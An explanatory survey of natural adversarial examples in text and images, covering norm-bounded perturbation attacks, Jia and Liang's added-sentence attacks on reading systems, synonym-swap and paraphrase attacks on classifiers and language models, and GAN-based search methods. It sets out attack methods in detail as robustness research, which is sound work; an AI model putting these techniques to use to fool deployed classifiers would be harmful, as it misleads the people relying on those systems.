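# Natural adversarial examples in language processing and their influence on image robustness research

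## Adversarial examples, norm bounds and the tasks involved

A natural adversarial example is an input that looks ordinary to people and contains no calculated noise, but still makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers developed the idea for text from 2017 on, and a related idea for images appeared in 2019. Both emerged alongside older research on adversarial examples, in which an attacker takes an input that the model handles correctly and alters it very slightly, in a direction computed to cause an error.

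One example in text is a question that spread online in early 2026 about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) shows Gemini and DeepSeek both recommending walking because the distance is short. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Opper asked each model the question once, and 42 answered "walk". In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-metre version twenty times with no other instructions and got the wrong answer every time. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures describe only the models of that period.

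*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) includes a photograph of a candle that ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, labels a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence. The picture contains no pumpkin or carved face, and nobody had edited it.

### Classifiers, confidence and average accuracy

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. It computes a probability for every label, say 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat, and returns the most probable one. That label's probability is the classifier's confidence. A language model writes free text, but forcing it to choose between "walk" and "drive", as Opper did, in effect turns it into a classifier with two labels.

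A classifier's confidence need not match its chance of being right. A classifier is calibrated if the two match at every confidence level, so that, for example, 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct. The candle was misclassified with 99.94% confidence, an error that a calibrated model could make about once in 1,700 answers at that level. It would take many such errors to show that the model is poorly calibrated on that kind of picture.

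The usual measure of a classifier is test accuracy, the average score on labelled examples $D$ that played no part in training:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} v(f(x),y)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer to input $x$, $y$ is the right answer, and $v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or something in between on tasks with partial credit. An average like this can hide a systematic failure. If a test set has 1,000 photographs of cows, 980 in pastures and 20 on beaches, a model that gets every pasture photograph right and every beach photograph wrong still has an accuracy of 98%.

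Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, argued that a model can do well on average at language tasks by picking up patterns that happen to hold for most test examples. At the time, the best system on their reading test scored 84.7, compared with 91.2 for people. They doubted that the system read nearly as well as people do, and tested this by adding distracting sentences to the passages.

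A test made up only of hard cases can overstate a model's ability. A model that always answered "drive" would score 100% if every question were about going to a car wash, but it would be wrong about posting a letter 50 metres away. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore scored models on pairs of questions, one in which the hidden constraint applies and one in which it does not. Ordinary accuracy had overstated the ability of all ten models, and the paired scores changed their ranking.

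### Small perturbations and the norm bound

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, credit earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues with discovering that neural networks misclassify inputs only slightly different from ones they classify correctly. The 2014 paper defines adversarial examples as inputs made by applying "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" to examples from a dataset, so that the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. In its best-known example, adding a pattern invisible to a viewer makes the network classify an image of a panda as a gibbon.

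In February 2017, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, with Goodfellow as first author, gave a looser definition that drops the word "small" and covers any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Hendrycks and colleagues quote this version, and they need it because they picked photographs that a model already got wrong instead of perturbing images. In the broad sense that covers both perturbing and picking inputs, an adversarial example is an input designed or chosen to make a model give a wrong answer that people would not give.

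The narrow version is the one with a clean mathematical form. An image enters a classifier as a list of numbers, one for the red, green and blue of each pixel, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A norm measures the size of a change to that list. The most common choice in this field is the $L_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single number. For an image $x$ and a limit $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), the attacker may use any image in the set

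$$S(x)=\{x' : \lVert x-x'\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

The attack then searches $S(x)$ for the image $x'$ that maximises the model's loss $L(\theta,x',y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The loss grows as the model gives less probability to the right label $y$. The fast gradient sign method, from the 2014 paper, takes a single step. It computes the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each pixel value, and moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves the image back into $S(x)$ if it has left.

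Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is adversarial training. At each training step, the trainer replaces the training images with attacked versions and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted change to that image will fool the model, whatever method an attacker uses, but this guarantee does not extend beyond $S(x)$.

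What counts as a small change to an image depends on the norm used to measure it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. With values scaled from 0 to 1, a common limit on the change to each is 8/255, or about 0.031. If every value changes by the full amount, the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squares) is 0.0314 × √150,528, or about 12.2. Two images of random noise are about 158 apart on that measure. But an attacker limited only to a Euclidean length of 12.2 could turn about 49 pixels from black to white, which a viewer might well notice.

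The 2014 paper also explains how many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. For a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. With the numbers above, that is about 4,700 times $m$. These changes all push the output the same way, whereas random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and its typical shift is only about 12 times $m$ if the weights are all equally large. Whether linearity is the main cause in deep networks is still disputed. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, trace the weakness instead to the range of images that a network confidently assigns to each class. In one standard network, that range spans more than 130,000 of the 150,528 input dimensions, compared with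 roughly 20 for natural images of a class.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which a model correctly classifies both the original and every member of $S(x)$. Researchers cannot check every member, so they run several strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more errors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Salvatore and colleagues report a network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at a limit of 8/255. By 2017, adversarial training had raised robust accuracy to 46% against the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried. It has improved since, but as of March 2026 networks were still far less robust than human vision.

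The norm bound is appealing largely because, if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, every image in $S(x)$ shows what $x$ shows. A researcher can then generate any number of attacked images without checking their labels. But the bound excludes most of the ways in which real inputs differ. Moving a camera slightly changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255, though any viewer still sees the same scene. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes this point about natural variation in general, and replaces the added noise with a learned function that changes an image as natural variation would. The candle photograph is even further from the norm-bounded setting, because it is not a perturbed copy of a correctly classified original.

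Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, which holds up on naturally occurring data but is exposed as a façade at points that the data would hardly ever produce. Natural adversarial examples fit badly with this early interpretation because they are naturally occurring inputs on which classifiers fail.

### The tasks

Six tasks supply nearly all the evidence on the subject.

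In reading comprehension, a model has to answer a question using a given passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the standard dataset, *SQuAD*, from 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid online workers wrote its 107,785 questions and marked each answer as a stretch of words in the passage. For example, one passage says that precipitation "falls under gravity", the question asks what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". The usual score, F1, gives partial credit when the model's answer shares some words with the marked one.

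Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes a second sentence, the hypothesis, certainly true (entailment), certainly false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails that some men are playing a sport. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a corpus of 570,152 such pairs. Workers saw a photo caption without the photo and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. About a tenth of the pairs were then judged again, and all five people who had labelled a pair agreed in only 58% of cases. When a premise about an older and a younger man smiling was paired with a hypothesis about two men laughing at cats on the floor, four people chose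 neutral and one chose entailment. The majority vote, here neutral, is treated as the correct answer.

In sentence completion, a model reads the start of a description and picks the most plausible continuation from a few candidates. In machine translation, it translates a sentence from one language into another. Many outputs can be correct, so deciding what counts as an error takes more care. ImageNet classification means naming the main object in a photograph from a list of 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to household objects. In visual question answering, the model receives a photograph and a question, such as what colour the bus is, and returns a short answer.

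### Spurious cues, distribution shift and transfer

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset without being part of the task, such as the pasture behind a cow. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. *BrainBench* (2026) explains the car wash error similarly. Walking is nearly always sensible when a destination is close, so a model learns "nearby" as a cue for "walk" and applies it even when the car has to be there. Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because the model's success rate rose from 0% to 85% when Jo had it set out the situation and the task before answering.

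A spurious cue does little harm within the dataset and may even raise the test score, since the test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples and carry the same cue. It starts to reduce accuracy under distribution shift, when the test data differ from the training data. The shift can be accidental, as when a model trained on clear close-ups is tested on photographs taken through fog, or deliberate, as when someone searches for photographs of cows on beaches. Most natural adversarial examples are found deliberately, which limits what a score on them can mean. Wu and colleagues kept questions for their benchmark because a strong model had failed on them, and they warn that the benchmark exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use. Their best model avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, but this does not imply that it would fail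 on nearly half of ordinary questions.

Transfer means that examples chosen to fool one model also fool models that were not used to choose them. The earliest work on perturbed images found transfer across networks with different designs and different training data. OpenAI describes how an attacker who cannot see inside the target model can train a substitute, build examples against it, and try them on the target. With natural examples, transfer gives evidence about why models fail. If photographs selected against one network also fool others, as those in the 2019 collection did, the failure is probably not specific to that network. It may come from cues that all of the networks learned. It may also come from wrong labels, since a good model's correct answer is counted as an error when the photograph is mislabelled.

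### What "natural" has meant

Authors have used the word "natural" for three properties, and an input can have one of them without the others.

In some papers, a "natural" input is one that is likely under the data distribution, meaning that it resembles what the source of the data would produce, even if a machine generated it. In others, it is one that a person wrote, usually to defeat a model. In the image work of 2019, it is one found unmodified in the world. The candle photograph is natural in this last sense, though it may be an unlikely picture by the standards of the training set. Language models generated and rewrote most of the benchmark questions of Wu and colleagues, and another model rated how much each one sounded like an everyday query. These questions may well be likely sentences, although no person wrote them and they were not found in the world. A result about inputs that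 are natural in one sense does not carry over to the other senses without further evidence.

The literature on adversarial training uses "natural" in another sense. By a "natural example" or a "naturally trained" network, Mądry and colleagues mean only that no attacker has perturbed the data, and the model classifies most of their natural examples correctly.

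## Why a small-perturbation bound does not work for text

A tight enough norm bound on changes to an image keeps its label correct. Text has no equivalent bound, because changing even one letter or word can change the right answer.

A small-perturbation bound fails partly because text is discrete. A pixel value can move by 0.001, but a word can only be kept or replaced. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) points out that readers can therefore notice every change to a sentence. The loss also has no gradient with respect to discrete words, so the fast gradient sign method cannot be applied to them directly. An attacker could instead use the gradient with respect to word vectors, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words. But replacing every word with one whose vector is close to its own produces sentences that look odd to any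 reader.

The larger difficulty is that changing one word can change the meaning of a sentence. Jia and Liang take the sentence "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and replace Tesla with Tadakatsu and 1880 with 1881. Most of the words still match, but the two sentences report different events. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) use Shakespeare's line about comparing someone to a summer's day. Turning "summer" into "winter" takes four letter changes and gives the line a different meaning, while their badly misspelt version takes nine edits and is still readable. A limit of nine edits would admit both versions. A limit of three would exclude both, but would still let an attacker turn "now funny" into "not funny".

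A visible change to text can still be harmless. For example, contracting "What is" to "What's" doesn't change the answer to a question. But something other than a small-perturbation bound has to guarantee that the label stays the same. Preserving meaning is the obvious candidate, though it doesn't always preserve the label. Morris and colleagues note that "wherefore" means "why", but swapping them changes the right answer if the task is to tell Early Modern English from modern English.

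### Adding a sentence instead of changing one

Jia and Liang kept the requirement that the label stay correct and loosened the one about distance. They define an adversary as a function $A$ that takes a passage $p$, a question $q$ and its answer $a$, and sometimes the model $f$ as well, and returns an altered version $(p',q',a')$. A model's adversarial accuracy is its average score on the altered versions:

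$$\mathrm{Adv}(f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big(f(p',q'),a'\big),\qquad (p',q',a')=A(p,q,a,f)$$

This number is meaningful only if the altered example is valid, meaning that a person reading $p'$ would judge $a'$ to be the right answer to $q'$. Jia and Liang also require the altered example to be "close" to the original, but they do not define a measure of closeness.

The direct counterpart of an image attack would be to paraphrase the passage or the question. Jia and Liang decided against this because programs could not yet paraphrase reliably enough. Instead, they added one sentence to the end of the passage and left the question, the answer and the existing text unchanged. The example stays valid as long as the new sentence does not contradict the true answer, which is fairly easy to ensure because changing a word or two in a statement usually makes it about something else.

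Image attacks exploit oversensitivity, where a little noise makes a network label an image a gibbon although the meaning of the image has not changed. The method tests instead for overstability, where a reading system answers a question about ABC from a sentence about NBC because it treats statements that share most of their words as equivalent.

Their main attack, AddSent, builds the extra sentence in four steps. The paper works through the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

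1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms from WordNet, a database of English word senses, and swaps names and numbers for nearby words in a space of word vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If the program finds nothing to change, it returns the original example.
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the true one. Jia and Liang prepared one stock answer for each of 26 types. The true answer here is a proper noun of no more specific type, for which the stock answer is "Central Park".
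3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five paid workers each edit the statement to fix its grammar, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer. The program tries each surviving version on the model and keeps the one that draws the worst answer.

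AddSent therefore needs to query the model a few times. A variant, AddOneSent, needs no access to the model because it adds one of the surviving versions at random.

AddAny does not require the added text to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and goes through them repeatedly, trying replacements from a pool of common words and words from the question. Each time, it keeps the word that most lowers the model's expected score. This requires the model's probabilities as well as its answers, and can take thousands of queries for one example. The resulting strings are gibberish that asserts nothing, so they can hardly contradict the true answer. AddCommon works the same way but draws replacements only from the common words.

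### How far the scores fell

Jia and Liang ran the attacks on 1,000 randomly sampled questions from SQuAD's development set. They designed the attacks using four systems, the single and ensemble versions of two networks, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. They then tested AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve other published systems that they had not used in the design.

| Average F1 | Four systems | All sixteen | People |
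|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | – | – |
| AddAny | 6.7 | – | – |

Every system's score fell sharply. The least affected, one of two versions of Mnemonic Reader, dropped from 78.5 to 46.6 under AddSent.

People also scored 13.1 points lower under AddSent, but most of that drop comes from how AddSent selects examples, so it doesn't show that many of the examples were unfair. For each question, AddSent tries up to five versions and keeps the worst result. A different group of three workers answered each version, and some groups make mistakes even on unaltered text. If each group failed on 7.4% of questions, independently of the others, at least one group in five would fail on 32% of them even if all five read the same unaltered passage. The real effect is smaller because some questions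 have fewer versions and people tend to make mistakes on the same hard ones. AddOneSent doesn't select examples this way, so its human score is fairer. Under AddOneSent, people lost 3.4 points and the sixteen systems lost 28.8.

The errors also suggest that the added sentence caused most of the models' new mistakes, but not most of the people's. When one of the four main systems went from right to wrong under AddSent, it took its new answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People did so in only 27.3% of their new errors. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the examples that had fooled the combined BiDAF system. In one, the added sentence could pass as an answer to the question because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven had minor grammatical faults, such as saying that the Alaskan Archipelago "are made up almost entirely of hamsters".

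Word overlap explains much of the pattern. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the cases in which the combined BiDAF system withstood AddSent, but only 11.8% of those in which it failed. Changing one word in a short question may leave little for a model to match, whereas most of the words in a long question stay the same. The system also did better when the question repeated a stretch of the original passage word for word, presumably because the sentence containing the true answer then matched the question more closely. Since every SQuAD question has its answer somewhere in the passage, a model can do well on the ordinary test by looking for the best-matching sentence, even though overlap is a spurious cue.

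### Transfer and retraining

Sentences that AddSent chose against one system also fooled the others. Those chosen against the combined BiDAF system lowered the single Match-LSTM system's score to 32.7, not far above the 27.3 it scored on sentences chosen against itself. AddAny's strings transferred less well. The same Match-LSTM system scored 48.8 on strings chosen against BiDAF and 7.6 on strings chosen against itself. AddAny's very low scores therefore owe a good deal to quirks of the model under attack, while AddSent mostly exploits a weakness that the models share. AddOneSent supports this reading, since it lowered every model's score without using any model's output.

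Jia and Liang then tried to remove the weakness through training. Running the whole procedure on the training set would have cost too much in wages, so they used the raw sentences from step 3. They trained one BiDAF system on the original data plus these examples and another on the original data alone. The added examples raised the AddSent score from 34.8 to 70.4 and only lowered the score on unaltered passages from 75.8 to 75.1.

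They then changed the attack in two ways, putting the extra sentence at the start of the passage and using different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" where AddSent had used "Jeff Dean". The retrained system scored 39.2 on this version, against 34.3 for the ordinary one. The retrained system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject a short list of names. I think this is the most useful result in the paper for anyone reading later claims of robustness, because testing on the same kind of attack used in training would not have revealed the weakness.

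Jia and Liang never call their examples natural. They use the word "unnatural" once, for the raw sentences from step 3, before workers repaired them. Even after repair, a sentence about an NBC division of Central Park is unlikely to appear in an encyclopaedia, and nobody found it in one.

### Measuring the distance in meaning

Other researchers still required a small change but judged its size by how much it altered the meaning. The test then measures oversensitivity again, since a model that changes its answer when the meaning stays the same has made a mistake.

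Alzantot and colleagues generated adversarial texts by swapping words for synonyms. In their threat model (what an attacker can see, change and gain), the attacker can submit texts and see the model's answers and confidence, but not its internals. To make one swap, their program picks a word at random and finds its eight nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors. Other researchers had adjusted these vectors to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. The program drops any neighbour beyond a set distance, uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the surrounding words, and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

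A genetic algorithm combines the swaps. It starts with 60 altered copies of the text, favours the copies closest to fooling the model, mixes pairs of them word by word, and swaps another word in each result. It stops when a copy fools the model or after 20 rounds. It can change at most 20% of the words in a film review and 25% in a natural language inference hypothesis.

The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and 70% of the inference pairs that the models had classified correctly. In one review, it replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" and "kids" with "youngsters", which changed the model's classification from negative to positive. Twenty volunteers judged 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They rated the difference between original and altered reviews at 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Alzantot and colleagues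 describe this difference as small, though the rating is close to the middle of the scale.

*Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) used the paraphrasing that Jia and Liang had put aside. Its program translates a sentence into other languages and back, scores the results for similarity of meaning, and looks for one that changes the model's answer. It then generalises these cases into replacement rules. A reading system answered 1,230 km when asked how long the Rhine is, but "more than 1,050,000" when the question ended with a second question mark. Doubling the question mark made 3% of the system's correct answers wrong. In visual question answering, changing "color" to "colour" did the same to 2.2%.

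Ribeiro and colleagues regarded these as bugs that ordinary users would run into, and contrasted them with noise-altered images, which they did not consider natural. They also objected that closeness inside a generative model, the measure used by Zhao, Dua and Singh, does not guarantee that two sentences mean the same thing.

Their own scorer made mistakes too. Experts reviewed 20 proposed rules for each task and judged that, on average, 17.3 preserved meaning for film reviews but only 8.7 did for visual questions. Retraining on the accepted rules reduced the share of correct answers that those rules turned wrong from 12.6% to 1.4% on visual questions, and from 12.6% to 3.4% on reviews. That test used the same rules as the training, so the models may have learned to handle only those rules, a possibility Jia and Liang had exposed by moving their sentence.

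### What people made of the word swaps

Morris and colleagues checked the genetic method of Alzantot and colleagues and a faster synonym-swap program, TextFooler. They asked people to rate whether the changes had preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic method 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting" film with a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling" one with a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic method's.

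These ratings are compatible with the 92.3% from the earlier study because the two studies measured different things. A review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably negative. The genetic method did well at preserving the label, which is what counts for validity, but poorly at preserving the meaning, which is necessary to show that a model is oversensitive. Morris and colleagues add that people asked how "similar" two texts are tend to give high ratings when only a few words differ.

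They then tightened TextFooler until people agreed, on average, that it preserved meaning. The new version required replacement words and altered sentences to match the originals much more closely, and it rejected any swap that introduced a grammatical error. Its meaning ratings rose to about 4 on all three datasets that people judged. Its success rate against BERT, a language model widely used at the time, fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on one set of film reviews, and by at least 71 percentage points on each of five datasets.

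Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. Their result better supports a weaker claim, that most of the original successes depended on loose standards, because a strict filter also rejects some valid swaps that might have fooled the model. The successes that passed the filter were real. In one, changing "film" to "films" in a sentence advising readers to skip it changed BERT's prediction from negative to positive.

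Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause in the lists of replacement words. One popular attack takes synonyms from WordNet without checking which sense of the word the sentence uses. "Recommend" can mean to praise or to push for something, so the attack may turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it". Of 26,600 swaps by this attack, only 20.2% matched the sense in the sentence. Lists drawn from word vectors did worse, averaging 0.22 matching synonyms among 30 candidates. These counts rely on WordNet, which omits many acceptable near-synonyms, but the omissions alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

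In the largest of these human studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) had 378 people judge more than 3,000 texts. The study covered nine word-swap attacks on short film and service reviews. People gave the expected label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. Since they disagreed with the labels of about 11% of the originals, the attacks account for about 17 points of the 28% disagreement on the altered texts.

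The attacks also varied widely around this average. Four of them, including TextFooler and a faster version of the genetic method, did not differ significantly from the originals. Two others, BAE and CLARE, reached only 55.4%, barely better than guessing between positive and negative. Both use a language model to propose words that fit the context, and a word can fit the context while meaning the opposite of the word it replaces. People suspected a computer of altering 60.33% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals.

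*Double Perturbation* (2021) reports milder results for synonym swaps. Annotators gave the same sentiment before and after a swap for 85% of original texts and 71% of the texts that the attack had flagged as vulnerable. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) suggests that restricting changes to single-word swaps may be unrealistic even when people write the examples, and that changing whole phrases might work better.

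### Checks from 2025 and 2026

Automatic measures of meaning still miss much of what people notice. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, report an attack that fooled classifiers more than 99% of the time. On a fact-checking task, its texts scored 0.84 out of 1 for automatically measured similarity of meaning against the hardest model. Human judges, looking almost entirely at texts from that task and model, found that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. The sample came from one dataset, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the automatic score did not reveal the problem. *SPARTA* (2025), which presents an attack that uses paraphrases, likewise reports that hand-labelling 310 pairs of prompts showed its automatic detector accepted too many false paraphrases.

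*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina et al., 2025) applied BAE to 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Accuracy fell from 74% to 52% for Qwen2-7B and from 69% to 53% for Llama-3.1-8B. The study relied only on automatic constraints to preserve the questions' meaning, and BAE is one of the two attacks whose altered reviews people could barely label. Some of the accuracy loss may therefore come from altered questions for which the listed answer was no longer correct.

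Paraphrasing has improved far more than word swapping. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), five human annotators agreed in over 92% of cases that paraphrases filtered by language models kept the original meaning. Models still answered these paraphrases inconsistently. Jia and Liang turned to added sentences in 2017 because it was hard to generate paraphrases that reliably kept the meaning, but that objection is now much weaker.

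*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) defines preserved meaning by the task, so a change counts as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. Of the cases checked, 99.8% met this standard, judged mostly by a language model, with experts labelling a smaller sample. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging type of paraphrase lowered scores by an average of 0.38 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 for GPT-5 running with minimal reasoning. Typos, spacing changes and similar noise lowered them by 6.49 and 9.32 points. Newer models have since replaced both models.

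The small paraphrase losses may understate how sensitive the models are to rewording, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have put the questions into more standard wording. Romanou and colleagues also did not search for changes that would fool a particular model, so their figures measure sensitivity to ordinary variation in wording and typing, whereas the 2018 attacks measured how often such a search could find a failure.

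## Natural in the sense of likely under the data distribution

Word-swap attacks edit a real sentence and then check whether the result still reads well. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (October 2017), Zhao, Dua and Singh instead started by training a model to produce ordinary-looking inputs, then searched its outputs for ones that change a classifier's answer. They applied the same method to both images and text, and their paper contains an early use of the phrase "natural adversarial examples".

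They argued that a deployed classifier is unlikely to encounter an input altered by worst-case noise. Such an input reveals a weakness in the classifier but little about how it handles variation that does occur, such as a change in lighting. They also objected that the text methods of the time often produced ungrammatical sentences or, like Jia and Liang's, needed people to correct the sentences.

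### Searching a generator's inputs

The method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. A generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image or a sentence, while a critic is trained to distinguish the generator's output from real data. After successful training, almost any $z$ produces output that resembles the training data, and nearby values of $z$ tend to produce similar outputs. For MNIST, a standard set of scanned handwritten digits, $z$ has 64 numbers.

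To start from a particular input $x$, the method needs the $z$ that would produce it. Zhao and colleagues train another network for this, the inverter $I$, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\lVert G(I(x))-x\rVert+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathcal{L}(z,I(G(z)))\big]$$

The left-hand term is small when inverting $x$ and regenerating it gives back something close to $x$. The other term is small when the inverter recovers the random vector behind a generated item, with $\mathcal{L}$ measuring the mismatch. The natural adversarial example $x^*$ for a classifier $f$ is then

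$$x^*=G(z^*),\qquad z^*=\arg\min_{\tilde z}\lVert\tilde z-I(x)\rVert\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ f(G(\tilde z))\neq f(x)$$

$x^*$ is the generator's output for the vector nearest to $I(x)$ at which the classifier's prediction changes. The search uses only the classifier's predictions, so the method also works on models without gradients, such as random forests.

The simpler of their two algorithms, iterative stochastic search, starts with $r=0$ and draws $N$ random vectors at distances between $r$ and $r+\Delta r$ from $I(x)$. It runs each vector through the generator and gives the output to the classifier. If no vector changes the classifier's prediction, the algorithm increases $r$ by $\Delta r$ and tries again. Otherwise it returns the closest vector that changed the prediction. With the image settings, $N=5000$ and $\Delta r=0.01$, reaching a distance of 1.61 takes about 800,000 queries.

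Hybrid shrinking search starts with a wide range instead. If any sampled vector changes the answer, the distance of the closest one becomes the new outer limit. If none does, the search samples only the outer half of the range, more densely. Once the range is narrower than $\Delta r$, the search steps inward shell by shell and stops after a set number of failures in a row. This method was about four times faster and gave similar results. Both algorithms sample at random and can miss a closer vector, so the distance they return is an upper limit on the true minimum.

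The changes to digits are often easy to interpret. For example, fading the vertical stroke of a 5 can make LeNet, an early image-recognition network, classify it as a 3.

### The grilling man and the standing couple

Sentences have no pixel values for a generator to output, so Zhao and colleagues used an adversarially regularised autoencoder for text. Its encoder compresses a sentence into a code of 300 numbers, and its decoder turns a code back into words. A generator learns to turn random vectors of 100 numbers into codes that a critic cannot distinguish from those of real sentences. The inverter maps codes back to vectors. The system can therefore encode a sentence, map its code to a vector, change the vector slightly, and use the generator and decoder to turn the result into a new sentence. They trained the system on SNLI sentences of up to ten words.

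For natural language inference, the program changes the hypothesis but not the premise. In the main example, the premise is "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" and the hypothesis is "The man is walking his dog". The right label is contradiction, which all three classifiers predicted.

- The weakest classifier, which averages word vectors, switched to entailment for "The man is walking by the dog".
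- An LSTM, a network that reads the words in order, switched to entailment for "The person is walking a dog".
- TreeLSTM, which also uses the sentence's grammatical structure, switched to neutral for "A man is winning a race".

The sentences about a dog expose real errors, since nothing in the premise implies a dog. The sentence about a race is less clearly an error, because it could describe a different man, which would make "neutral" defensible. This new hypothesis also has little in common with the old one.

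Translation has no fixed list of labels, so Zhao and colleagues defined success by a test on the output. One test was whether the German translation contained "stehen" (to stand). Starting from "A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk", the search found "A man and woman stand on the bench", which Google Translate correctly rendered as "Ein Mann und eine Frau stehen auf der Bank". Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such cases reveal no weakness and suggest using them to help people learn a language.

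A stricter test, which searched for English sentences with two verbs whose translations had only one, did find mistakes. "She is cooking dressed for a wedding" became "Sie kocht für eine Hochzeit", which means "She is cooking for a wedding". A fluent mistranslation like this is easy to miss, and a person might type the English sentence even though it is a little odd.

### Distance, accuracy and human judgement

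Zhao and colleagues also proposed using the distance $\Delta z=\lVert z^*-I(x)\rVert$ to compare classifiers without labelled data. They measured it on 100 digits and 1,260 sentences, and ran a small study in which people judged the results.

| Classifier | Test accuracy | Average $\Delta z$ | Needed the largest change | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: random forest | 90.45% | 1.24 | 22% | 88% |
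| Digits: LeNet | 98.71% | 1.61 | 78% | 71% |
| Inference: word average | 62.04% | 0.12 | 15% | – |
| Inference: LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 18% | 86% |
| Inference: TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | 66% | 78% |

"Judged natural" means that a digit looked handwritten or that a sentence was grammatical. The percentages are rough because the study used only 20 digits, with 13 responses to each question, and 20 sentence pairs, with 4 responses to each question. People also judged the changes to these digits more natural than changes made with the fast gradient sign method 78% of the time.

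More accurate classifiers needed larger changes. The same pattern held across 80 digit classifiers that differed in size, training data and regularisation, so $\Delta z$ is plausibly a rough guide to accuracy among models trained in the usual way. It isn't a safe guide in general, because a useless classifier that gave every input the same label would have no adversarial examples under this definition and so would appear perfectly robust.

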